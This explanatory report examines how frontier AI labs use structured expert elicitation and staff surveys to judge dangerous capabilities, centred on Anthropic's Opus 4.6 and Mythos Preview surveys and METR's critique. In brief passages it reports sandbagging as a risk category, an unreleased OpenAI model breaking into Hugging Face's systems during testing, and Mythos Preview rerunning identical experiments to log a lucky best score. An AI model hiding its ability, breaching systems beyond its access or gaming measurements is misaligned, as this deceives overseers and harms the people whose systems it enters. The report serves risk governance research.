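# Structured expert elicitation for risk decisions inside frontier AI labs

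## Risk judgements in AI labs and the methods for collecting them

Structured expert elicitation is a fixed procedure for obtaining and combining experts' estimates of quantities that nobody can measure directly. The organisers ask several experts the same precise question, collect the answers privately, show the group a summary without names, let everyone revise, and combine the final answers by a rule they chose beforehand. Engineers and public agencies have used versions of it for decades to estimate, for example, how often a reactor component will fail.

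Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety policy built around capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards or do further analysis. Someone has to judge whether a new model has crossed a threshold and, if it has, how likely serious harm is. Often no test can settle these questions, and a few senior people can sway the answers, sometimes without meaning to.

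### Why labs fall back on judgement

Tests of dangerous abilities are most informative when the model fails them. If a model cannot do the easy parts of a cyberattack, the lab can rule out that it can do the hard parts. Once strong models all score near the top, the test is saturated, and the lab can conclude from a high score only that the model's ability is beyond the test's range.

By February 2026 Anthropic was already relying on judgement for one of its main thresholds, the ability to automate entry-level AI research. The company determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold. But it acknowledged in the change log to its safety policy that ruling the threshold out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). It published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model to avoid relying on those assessments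 alone.

The threshold for automated research in the current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) leaves even more to judgement. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The threshold also counts as crossed if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the rate there would be without much help from AI, and finds it plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. No benchmark measures what a company expects, or how fast the field would have moved without AI's help. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

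A model's results in a safety test may also differ from what it can do in real use. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes this problem, called sandbagging, among its research categories. One remedy it lists is to assume a conservative upper bound on the model's true ability, but choosing that bound again requires judgement.

The harms that labs assess have no track record from which to estimate risk, unlike car accidents, which insurers can price using millions of past cases. OpenAI reserves its highest grade, Critical, for capabilities that could open a new route to severe harm "with no ready precedent". It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) also finds no stable scientific consensus for labs to consult, and attributes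 this to the pace of technical change.

Labs may also have only days to make a risk judgement. In early August 2026, a few days of internal testing pointed to a large jump in the hacking ability of Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, reports that the company had concluded the night before, based on the test results and "expert assessments", that it could not rule out Critical capability. After more evidence and more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported on 1 September that Astra did meet the threshold. OpenAI could not wait those three and a half weeks to act. It extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools as soon as it had made the provisional judgement, as explained in its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

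OpenAI had earlier misjudged a model in the opposite direction. During testing, another of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was not monitoring that model. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki attributed this to the company underestimating what the model could do. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, so underestimating the model's ability left a gap in its safeguards.

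In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) reviewed techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and strongly recommended that AI companies use the Delphi method, a form of structured expert elicitation. They also warned that such techniques are "by no means sufficient" and that labs need to test directly for dangerous capabilities as well.

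### Estimates and decisions

Suppose a lab asks six specialists how likely it is that, within a year of a model's release, someone will use it to carry out a billion-dollar cyberattack that they could not have carried out without it. The panel estimates 2%. Whether the lab should release the model at that level of risk is a separate decision, which also depends on how much the model would help defenders, whether a competitor is about to release something equally strong, who would bear the damage, and how much risk a private company may impose on strangers.

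Two executives who both estimate the risk at 2% can still disagree about whether to release a model. Executives can also agree on a release when one privately believes the risk is 0.1% and the other believes it is 5%, and nobody will notice this fifty-fold difference if the meeting covers only the release decision.

Risk managers distinguish risk analysis, which estimates how likely and how severe a harm is, from risk evaluation, which judges whether the risk is acceptable. Koessler and Schuett place the Delphi method under analysis, and Ziosi and colleagues treat the two as distinct stages with different open problems. Structured elicitation helps with analysis because it is a tool for estimating quantities. Using it to have a panel vote on whether to release a model would be a misuse, because that decision depends on values and on who has the authority to make it.

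In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Risk estimates can inform such a decision, but they can't determine it without a judgement about how much risk is tolerable.

The two tasks affect each other. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk from AI depends on what developers do, and he rejects the picture of AI as a throw of dice with a fixed chance of disaster. If he is right, a harm has no single probability. The specialists need to know which safeguards to assume, and a lab weighing two sets of safeguards needs an estimate for each.

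### Who decides at the three labs

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Internal specialists assess the risks and draft the report, and colleagues comment on the draft. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, writes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that these reports go further than the documents that accompany individual models, because they assess overall risk and give the company's reasons for going ahead.

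The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive responsible for applying the policy, then make "the ultimate determination" on the adequacy of the risk assessment and the plans for development and release. Afterwards they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect members of the board. The board and the Trust must approve the report only when marginal risk plays a major role in the case for proceeding, meaning the company argues that its models add relatively little to dangers that other developers' models create anyway.

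So the same two people judge both the estimate and the decision. This is normal in a company, but it means the specialists know whose approval they need as they draft. Anthropic asks for "comprehensive internal feedback" on the report, but its published procedure does not specify how the specialists should reach a joint estimate when they disagree.

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025. A Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company approves the descriptions of how harm could come about and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the committee would be independent and chaired by Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. The framework does not identify the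 advisory group's members, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, an April 2025 article.

These arrangements may not last. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework, though OpenAI still applied the existing thresholds to Astra in September. It is also unclear who now carries out the assessments. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026).

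Google DeepMind's counterpart is the Frontier Safety Framework. The company published the third version in September 2025. Under the February 2025 version, internal councils, including the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council, review and approve the company's response when a model reaches an alert threshold.

### Four ingredients and where they came from

Structured elicitation is largely a set of fixes for the known faults of meetings, which are the obvious way to get an estimate from a group of specialists.

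Anonymity keeps experts from deferring to rank, because they cannot tell which estimate came from the chief scientist, and it lets them change their minds without losing face. Repeated rounds let experts revise their first answers, which often rest on one person's partial knowledge, when they learn of something new such as an overlooked test result. Controlled feedback keeps the people who talk most from dominating. A facilitator, who runs the exercise but gives no estimate, sends everyone a summary of the answers with the experts' rationales, the written reasons for their estimates, so that a good argument from a quiet person reaches the whole group. The fixed rule for combining answers prevents the chair from announcing "the sense of the room" or discounting an awkward estimate after seeing it.

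Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer combined anonymity, repeated rounds and controlled feedback in the Delphi method at RAND, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force, and described it in a 1963 paper. They had asked seven experts to take the position of a Soviet planner and estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions output by a given amount. The answers converged over several questionnaires, but nobody could check whether they had become more accurate, and the method has had this weakness ever since. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft, addressed it in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*. In his classical model, experts also answer seed questions, whose answers the organiser knows or will soon know, and those who do well on them get more weight in the combined estimate. This performance weighting replaces equal weighting and weighting by seniority.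 The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate), which Mark Burgman, Anca Hanea and colleagues developed in the 2010s, reintroduced discussion. Experts make private estimates, discuss them, and then estimate privately again without having to agree.

### Calibration

Cooke's idea requires a measure of how good a person's probabilities are. The usual starting point is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Suppose an expert gave a probability of 20% to each of 50 events. If about 10 of them occurred, the expert is well calibrated at that level. If 25 occurred, the expert's "20%" meant 50% in practice, and a lab that planned around 20% would have been badly underprepared.

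An expert can be well calibrated without being informative. If one event in five happens overall, an expert who says "20%" every time is perfectly calibrated but never helps anyone tell a dangerous case from a safe one.

Experts' accuracy is harder to test when probabilities are small, as they are for the risks that worry labs most. Suppose an expert assigns 1% to each of 100 independent events, and none of them happens. If 1% was right, the chance of that outcome was 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. If the true figure was 2%, the chance was still about 13%. A hundred resolved questions therefore barely distinguish an accurate expert from one who understates the risk by half, and no lab has that many resolved forecasts about catastrophes. Organisers have to test experts on related questions with quicker answers, and hope that skill on those carries over.

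### Less influence for leaders, or better estimates?

Labs might want structured elicitation to reduce dominance and to make estimates more accurate. Dominance is influence on a group's answer that comes from rank, confidence or airtime rather than from better evidence. A method can achieve either aim without the other, though people who recommend these methods often don't distinguish between them.

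Suppose a lab is about to test a model on a new set of hacking tasks, and six staff members estimate what share it will solve. The head of research thinks 35%, while five colleagues privately think 50%, 55%, 55%, 60% and 70%. In an open meeting, the colleagues defer and the group settles on 35%. If they all answer privately and the group takes the median, the estimate is 55% and the head of research no longer dominates. If the model then solves 30% of the tasks, the fairer procedure has produced the less accurate estimate.

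Suppose the head of research has the best record on seed questions, so performance weighting gives that person half of the total weight. The estimates may well improve, but one senior person's influence also grows. This would not count as dominance, since the extra weight comes from measured accuracy, but a lab that adopted the method to spread influence more widely would be disappointed.

Some errors have nothing to do with rank. If all six people read the same flawed test report, the flaw affects every estimate, even if their names are hidden from one another. Averaging helps when people are wrong in different directions, but it does not remove an error they all share.

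The two aims also call for different evidence. A lab can study influence within its own exercise, for instance by comparing how far people move towards a leader's estimate when they know whose it is and when they don't. To study accuracy, it needs the true answers, which it doesn't have for catastrophes that haven't happened. Most of the evidence on accuracy therefore comes from questions whose answers are known or become known, such as those in general-knowledge quizzes and forecasting tournaments. A lab has to judge how much of this evidence applies to the risks of its own models.

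## How Anthropic has surveyed its own staff about dangerous capabilities

Anthropic's February 2026 survey about Claude Opus 4.6 is the best-documented case of a lab assessing a dangerous capability by asking its staff. Anthropic published the main question and a tally of the answers. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and their developers' safety claims, later examined the questionnaire. As in a Delphi exercise, Anthropic collected individual answers to a set question, but it skipped most of the method's other steps.

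### Why the finding rested on a survey

To rule out the threshold for automating entry-level research, Anthropic had built a set of automated research tasks. Opus 4.6 passed most of them.

One task was to speed up a piece of low-level code. Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to make it 300 times faster. Opus 4.6 made it 190 times faster with Anthropic's standard scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) and 427 times faster with an experimental one. The model also scored 0.612 on a set of tasks modelled on Anthropic's own research projects. Anthropic had decided that it could confidently rule out the threshold only if the score was below 0.6.

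Most of these tests were saturated, so Anthropic based the determination primarily on a survey of 16 members of its technical staff, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6. It also had some supporting evidence from everyday use, in which the model still failed a significant number of real tasks that an entry-level researcher would have found easy.

Anthropic mainly asked its staff whether three months of improvements to scaffolding and tools could make Opus 4.6 a "drop-in" replacement for an L4, the company's grade for an entry-level researcher or engineer. Anthropic did not decide beforehand how many positive answers would mean the model had crossed the threshold. It wrote only that it would broadly expect a model past the threshold to receive "many affirmative responses" from staff across most or all areas of work.

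Anthropic had surveyed staff about earlier models too, but had focused on "power users", the employees who got the most out of Claude. This time it deliberately included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles. Anthropic explained that power users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, so their answers can exaggerate what the model would do elsewhere in the company, while people who seldom use a model have little basis for an opinion about it.

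The new sample also makes the survey hard to compare with earlier ones. Staff reported that Opus 4.6 had raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. Anthropic described these estimates as more modest than those in its earlier surveys, even though the model was newer and in most respects stronger. The change in respondents could explain the whole difference.

### From five positive answers to none

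Eleven of the 16 respondents thought a replacement within three months was unlikely. Three thought it likely, and two thought Opus 4.6 could already do the job. Several of these five had given other answers that seemed to contradict these views, for instance that the model probably couldn't handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection.

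In the published result, none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) listed this among the evidence for its conclusion that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was "very low".

Checking what respondents meant is sensible, because their answers can't be combined if one imagines a few weeks of tinkering with the scaffold and another imagines a large engineering project. But Anthropic followed up only on the positive answers, so the check could lower the number of positive answers but not raise it. The other eleven respondents could have misread the question too. Someone who answered "unlikely" might have been picturing a more senior researcher, or a replacement that worked with no supervision.

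The five may also have changed their minds less than the final tally suggests. Anthropic reported that no participant thought the model could do the job with current or near-future scaffolding, but added that some respondents felt it already could "given sufficiently powerful scaffolding and tooling". Both statements can be true if those respondents expected the scaffolding to take more than three months to build. In that case, their final answers were partly forecasts of how fast Anthropic's engineers would work.

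Anthropic's Alignment Stress Testing team reviewed and criticised the specialists' report on the model's capabilities. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive then concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. Anthropic acknowledged that its case for this was "more tenuous than for any previous model", and said that models would very probably cross the threshold in the near future.

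### METR's review

METR received unpublished material from Anthropic, including the survey questions, for its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The review was not fully independent, because Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, but Anthropic let it appear without redactions. METR concluded that the survey results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

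One of METR's main objections was that the lowest answer option, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", was too broad. The tally would have been zero positive answers out of 16 whether all 16 people had privately put the chance at 40% or at 1%, yet a lab would presumably want to take more precautions at 40%. METR recommended adding an option such as "very unlikely", defined as a chance below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

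METR also doubted that respondents' answers were well calibrated, citing its own trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity. It especially doubted that respondents who had spent little time with a model could judge the most it could achieve with better scaffolding. Anthropic noted in the Risk Report that the answers were based partly on use of pre-final versions of Opus 4.6. METR asked Anthropic to describe in future what access respondents had and for how long.

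The wording of the questionnaire leaned towards a negative finding. It was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", where ASL-4 meant AI Safety Level 4, the level tied to this threshold. It opened by stating in bold that the survey was one of the main inputs on ruling ASL-4 "out or in". The crucial question was in a table labelled as covering capabilities of an L4 "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought the title and opening might make employees somewhat more likely to give answers that ruled ASL-4 out, though it did not think mentioning the survey's purpose was inappropriate. It also thought the table's label might anchor employees towards understating what the model could do.

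Respondents could read the company's expectation on the form, so it could influence them without an executive speaking first. Anonymity alone would not remove that influence. On the other hand, Anthropic had little to lose from a positive finding, because it had already committed to the main additional safeguard, the sabotage report, whatever the survey found.

METR criticised the follow-up for a similar reason. Employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it had seen only summaries of the exchanges. It classed both this issue and the sample size of 16 as minor. Even so, if one in six of Anthropic's technical staff believed that the model could do the job, a random sample of 16 would miss all of them about 5% of the time.

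One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted them among those who thought the model fell short. In its original review, METR treated this as a significant problem and suggested reporting instead that 15 participants put the chance below 50% after follow-up and that one gave no direct answer. METR dropped the criticism from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the Risk Report.

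It dropped a smaller complaint for the same reason. The survey had asked about "modest" improvements to the scaffolding, but the Risk Report left out the word "modest". This made it look as if staff had ruled out a replacement even after a major engineering effort, which is a stronger claim than they made.

Two of METR's objections would apply even to a perfect survey. First, Anthropic asked about full automation, but AI could speed up research dramatically without it, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the direction. Second, Anthropic treated the automation of AI research as an early warning for other fields, such as weapons development, without explicitly arguing that AI research would be automated first.

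METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. Unpublished information from Anthropic, including examples of the model's mistakes, also suggested a lower risk. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the Risk Report.

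The eleven people who answered "unlikely" were therefore probably right, but this doesn't show that the survey was accurate. Even an event with a 40% chance probably won't happen, so the outcome doesn't distinguish a well-informed estimate of 1% from a badly informed estimate of 40%. No one knows what three months of determined work on scaffolding would have achieved, either.

### Mythos Preview and the officer's judgement

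Two months later Anthropic published the results of another survey, about Claude Mythos Preview, a considerably stronger model that it released only to selected partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for this model, dated 7 April, reports that one of 18 respondents thought the company already had a drop-in L4, and another four thought the model had a 50% chance of qualifying after three months of work on its scaffolding. This time Anthropic did not follow up with any respondents. It wrote that it suspected the numbers "would go down with a clarifying dialogue", as they had for Opus 4.6.

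Publishing the answers as people gave them was an improvement. But Anthropic brought back some of the earlier bias in its prediction by assuming that the five had misunderstood the question and the other thirteen had not.

The unadjusted counts for the two models are almost the same, at five of 16 for Opus 4.6 and five of 18 for Mythos Preview. Yet Anthropic described Mythos Preview's benchmark results as a "striking leap" over those of Opus 4.6. The leap may have done little to bring the model closer to doing an L4's job, or the survey may have been too small to detect the change. Even if the 18 had been a random sample, five positive answers would give a 95% confidence interval of about one in eight to one in two for the share of staff holding that view.

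The survey question also no longer matched the threshold. Under its new policy, Anthropic had to judge whether the model could compress two years of AI progress into one. It had asked staff whether the model could replace an entry-level employee, which is only indirect evidence of that ability. Anthropic claimed only that the survey was consistent with the model lacking it.

The finding was based mainly on a qualitative judgement by one executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, that Mythos Preview did not seem close to being able to substitute for Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, especially the senior ones. Anthropic wrote that it had used the model extensively and that the officer had formed this judgement from interactions with employees and observations of research in progress. It considered the decision informed but admitted that it was "inherently difficult to make its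 basis legible".

To illustrate that basis, the company published three examples of the model's failures. In one, Mythos Preview wrote a technical tutorial in which the user kept finding factual errors, even after asking it twice to check them. In another, it gave two confident but contradictory answers to a question that a single test could settle, and both its explanations were wrong. In the third, it ran about 160 more experiments, many of them on identical code, to get a lucky measurement that it could record as a new best. Anthropic chose these examples because it considered them representative. They help explain the officer's view, but testing that view would also require comparable examples of the model's successes and of human researchers' mistakes.

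The arrangement is close to the opposite of a Delphi exercise. Employees knew whom they were talking to, and the officer both decided how much weight each impression deserved and made the final determination. The officer may well have known more than any of the 18 respondents, and nothing in Anthropic's account shows that rank distorted the result. But there is no set of private probability estimates against which anyone could check the officer's conclusion.

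Anthropic also asked technical staff how much more productive Mythos Preview made them than they would be without AI. The geometric mean of their answers was about fourfold. Anthropic argued that this was far from enough to double the pace of progress, which also depends on having the computing power to test ideas at scale. It estimated that doubling the pace through higher productivity would take a gain roughly ten times as large.

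The argument depends on how strongly progress responds to researchers' productivity. If progress grows as a fixed power of productivity, Anthropic's figures imply an exponent of about 0.19, because 40 to the power of 0.19 is roughly 2. A fourfold productivity gain would then speed up progress by about 30%. With an exponent of 0.5, the same gain would double the rate of progress. Benchmarks can't measure this exponent, and informed people could easily disagree about it, so it would make a good question for a structured panel.

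Interviews with staff also supported the finding. Anthropic's index of its models' capabilities had risen 1.86 to 4.3 times as steeply in the period before Mythos Preview as it had earlier, depending on where the company placed the start of the change. Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances "to confirm" that they had worked without significant help from AI.

Anthropic also investigated several early claims that the model had made a major research contribution on its own. In each case the contribution appeared to be real, but smaller or of a different kind than people first thought. Here the company acknowledged that focusing on the positive claims introduced "some selection bias". Its follow-up to the Opus 4.6 survey had the same weakness.

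### The surveys and the Delphi method compared

Both surveys lack most of the features that distinguish a Delphi exercise from an ordinary questionnaire.

| Feature | Delphi method | Opus 4.6 survey | Mythos Preview survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | Experts chosen for relevant knowledge | 16 technical staff in a range of roles | 18 participants, roles not published |
| Form of answer | A number, such as a probability | Broad categories, the lowest covering 0–50% | Full list of options not published; results turn on a 50% chance |
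| Anonymity | Experts do not know who gave which answer | Organisers knew who gave which answer; no account of what colleagues could see | No account |
| Feedback | Everyone sees a summary of answers and reasons | No sign that respondents saw one another's reasons | No sign that respondents saw one another's reasons |
| Second round | Everyone may revise | Individual contact with five of 16 | None |
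| Rule for combining answers | Fixed beforehand | None fixed beforehand | None published |
| Use of the result | An estimate for the decision-makers | Main basis for the finding | Support for the officer's judgement |

Anthropic probably lost the most information by not giving respondents feedback. Respondents to the Opus 4.6 survey judged whether the model could replace an L4 in their own area of work. Two people who gave opposite answers could both have been right, if one worked on well-defined coding problems and the other maintained a large, poorly documented system. If everyone had seen a summary of the others' reasons, they could have worked out whether they disagreed about the model, the question or what an L4 does. Private conversations with five respondents could clear up misunderstandings on one side of the disagreement, but the other eleven learned nothing from them.

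A second round for all 16 would also have dealt with METR's complaint about selective follow-up, because everyone would have received the same clarification and a chance to answer again. If the five positive answers had still disappeared, the result would have been much more convincing.

### Later models and METR's advice

The contents of Anthropic's system cards for later models no longer list a staff survey as separate evidence, though staff opinions may still feed into the assessments. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, dated 9 June, has headings for the model's shortcomings compared with human researchers, examples of internal use, the capability index, internal measures of acceleration, automated tasks and external testing. Anthropic judged that the model remained well below the level of its human engineers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude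 Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, lists a new measure called CoBench and a group of "cross-cutting metrics" of acceleration, and the company reached much the same conclusion.

The change is in line with METR's advice to look for other signs of progress that might give earlier warning, such as trends in algorithmic efficiency or in spending on AI research. But METR's advice can't be the only reason for it, because Anthropic had already introduced the capability index in its April card, before METR finished its review.

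METR's advice on how to survey staff had little visible effect on Anthropic's survey for Mythos Preview, though Anthropic may have run that survey before METR sent it a list of disagreements on 25 March. The sample grew by only two people. Anthropic did not say how long participants had used the model, and its published results do not show whether a participant put the chance at 1% or 40%.

Better survey questions would have become more useful over the following months. In August, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company was seeing signs that its models' ability to carry out automated research was accelerating, an assessment that METR reviewed in November. Anthropic could have tracked how far staff expectations moved as the evidence changed by asking the same people for repeated probability estimates, which would show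 a shift from 2% to 20% that a count of people on one side of a 50% line would miss.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

It is unclear how much OpenAI and Google DeepMind rely on their own employees' opinions for comparable findings. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a pilot assessment of misalignment risks from AI agents that developers use internally. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta took part and gave METR non-public information about their internal use of AI and their pace of progress.

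Confidential disclosure lets one outside organisation question a lab's judgement, but other readers still can't check the exact survey question, how many people answered it, or what happened to answers that disagreed with the lab's conclusion. Anthropic disclosed enough about its Opus 4.6 survey for outsiders to find serious faults in it, so those faults are not evidence that its internal judgements are worse than those of labs that disclose less.

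## How leaders and early speakers change a group's judgement

Anthropic's staff answered its surveys individually. In a meeting, people hear other views before giving their own, and the view of a senior person or an early speaker can influence the others in three ways. People may defer to rank because they think the leader's job is to talk and theirs is to listen. They may keep quiet because they fear the consequences of disagreeing, such as a bad review or losing their job. Or they may copy an earlier speaker because they reasonably treat that person's view as evidence.

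Fear of the leader, unshared information and copying need different remedies. Hiding names protects people who are afraid of the leader, but it can't recover a fact that never came up because the leader talked for half the meeting. Having everyone answer at the same time prevents copying, but people who must sign their answers may still be afraid.

### Rank and talking time

*When Power Makes Others Speechless* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2013) tested how teams perform when their leader feels powerful. Some leaders first wrote a few sentences about a time when they had power over someone else. Leaders of the comparison teams had the same title but either skipped this exercise or wrote about a trip to the supermarket instead.

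In one experiment, teams of three tried to solve a murder mystery. All members received the same 45 clues, and each also had two or three that the others lacked. A team was unlikely to identify the murderer unless its members pooled these private clues. Leaders who had written about power took up more of the discussion, and their teams learned fewer of the private clues. Three of these 12 teams named the right suspect, while nine of the 12 comparison teams did. The other two experiments had results in the same direction.

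| Task | Teams compared | Leader's share of talking: wrote about power / comparison | Team result: wrote about power / comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated climb of Mount Everest | 20 | 33% / 19% | 59% / 76% of goals reached |
| Murder mystery | 24 | 42% / 33% | 25% / 75% of teams correct |
| Choosing a chief financial officer | 18 | 35% / 24% | 0% / 56% of teams correct |

Making one member feel powerful did not harm the team when that member had no formal title. In another 24 murder-mystery teams, one member of each team did a writing exercise, but nobody wore a "LEADER" name tag. Teammates found the members who had written about power somewhat more autocratic, but these members did not talk significantly more, and their teams solved the mystery about as often as the others. Tost and colleagues conclude that a domineering person needs the group to cooperate, and that people cooperate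 with someone who has formal authority but not with a pushy equal.

The hiring experiment also tested a simple remedy, a note telling some leaders that every member had something unique to contribute. Among teams whose leaders read the note, the effect of the writing exercise disappeared, and about half or slightly more chose the best candidate whether or not the leader had written about power.

These effects are very large for a few sentences of writing, and they come from small samples. The drop from 56% to zero comes from comparing nine teams with nine others. The improvement in decisions with the note was not statistically significant by the usual standard, and teammates estimated the talking times.

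The Many Co-Authors project lists Francesca Gino as the source of the data for all three experiments in this paper. The project asked her 143 collaborators where the data in their joint papers came from, and published their answers without vetting them. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025, after an investigation had found that she committed research misconduct in four other papers, which she denies. This is a reason not to rely heavily on the three experiments without an independent replication, though it isn't evidence that anything is wrong with them.

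### Copying earlier speakers

A group can go wrong through copying even if it has no boss and nobody is afraid. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows how. In its model, people take turns choosing between two answers. Each person has a private reading of the evidence that is more likely to be right than wrong, and sees what earlier people chose but not what they knew. Once the earlier choices outweigh any single reading, everyone who comes later ignores their own reading and follows those choices, a pattern called an informational cascade.

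A group of fifteen people might have to judge whether a new model has crossed a capability threshold. If each person's private judgement is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority in a secret vote will be wrong only when at least eight people are wrong, which happens about 5% of the time.

Now suppose they speak in turn, and the first person reports their own reading. If the second person's reading is different, the evidence is evenly balanced, and we can assume that they report their own. If the first two people both say "crossed", a third person whose reading is "not crossed" has two readings against their one, so they also say "crossed". The fourth person knows that the third would have said "crossed" whatever their own reading was, and so learns nothing from the third person's answer. The fourth person is therefore in the same position as the third, and so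 is everyone after them.

The first two people are both right 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and both wrong 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). In the remaining 42% of cases their answers cancel out, and the process restarts with the next two people. So the group settles on the wrong answer with a probability of 9 / (49 + 9), or about 15.5%.

The error rate has tripled even though everyone reasoned sensibly, because on average only about three and a half of the fifteen readings affect the outcome. Five people voting in secret would be wrong 16.3% of the time, and fifteen people speaking in turn do barely better.

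Speaking in turn also makes the group look far more certain than it should. In this example, all fifteen people give the same answer 58% of the time when they speak in turn, but less than 0.5% of the time in a secret vote. An executive who hears all fifteen agree may have heard only two independent opinions.

An expert leader who speaks first can make a group's judgement worse. Suppose the leader's reading is right 80% of the time, and everyone knows this. Everyone else should then trust the leader's reading over their own, so the group is wrong 20% of the time. If the leader had instead cast one of fifteen secret votes, the majority would have been wrong only about 4% of the time. To match that, a leader whom everyone follows would have to be right about 97% of the time.

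Unlike in the model, people in real meetings give reasons as well as verdicts, which helps because a reason can reveal private information that a bare "yes" conceals. Asking for probabilities should help too, since later speakers learn much more from "55%" and "95%" than from two identical votes. But a secret vote loses much of its advantage if everyone relies on the same flawed test.

### What happened when drug committees stopped voting in turn

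The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts for advice on its most difficult decisions about new drugs. Until summer 2007, members voted aloud, one after another, and could explain their votes as they cast them. At a 1999 meeting about the painkiller Vioxx, the chair asked one member to go first, and the member replied, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question." *Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2021) quotes this exchange from the transcript.

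Since August 2007, FDA committee members have voted simultaneously, at first by raising their hands and later by pressing buttons. Each member states and explains their vote only afterwards. The FDA made the change because it worried that early votes were influencing later ones. Simultaneous voting made copying harder, but the FDA kept the votes public, so members may still fear being known for an unpopular vote.

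Urfalino and Costa (2010), in *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees*, found that 17 of 38 votes held under the old system between January 2005 and July 2007 were unanimous. They attributed most of these to genuine agreement, because strong majorities were common and closely divided votes were rare. If they are right, changing the voting order should have made little difference.

Newham and Midjord analysed 10,466 votes cast on 813 questions between 1996 and 2014. Votes were unanimous on 48% of questions when members voted in turn and on 29% when they voted simultaneously, so the voting order seems to have made a considerable difference.

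To separate copying from real agreement, they fitted a model in which some members vote only on their own reading of the evidence and others also take account of earlier votes. They estimate that about half of the members were willing to be swayed, but that only 9% of the votes cast in turn would have gone the other way if the member hadn't seen the earlier votes. The second figure is much lower because earlier votes usually agreed with what a member already thought.

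Even a few members following earlier votes can make a group appear to agree much more than it does. In a simulation where the odds were even beforehand, voting in turn raised the share of unanimous results from 9% to 25%. Temporary members were more easily swayed, with 55% taking earlier votes into account, compared with 38% of regular members. Specialists whom a lab brings in for a single question may also be more easily swayed.

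Newham and Midjord also conclude that simultaneous voting makes committees more accurate, because it avoids the rare cases in which members herd around the wrong answer. The advantage is larger when members have poor information, as they often do about the risks of a new AI system. But this conclusion comes from their model of committee voting, not from what happened to the drugs.

Chan and Markou studied 563 committee meetings from 1999 to 2016 in *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*. Before the reform, 8.6% of the drugs that a committee recommended and the FDA approved were later withdrawn or discontinued because they were unsafe or ineffective. After the reform, 3.4% were. The committees recommended 72% of drugs after the reform, up from 67% before it, so they had not simply become more cautious.

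Six of 70 drugs were withdrawn before the reform and five of 145 after it, which is too few to support a firm conclusion. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in favour of simultaneous voting about one time in ten. New boxed warnings, the FDA's most serious label warnings, fell more sharply, from 14 of 43 drugs to six of 68. However, drugs approved later had spent less time on the market, so problems had less opportunity to surface.

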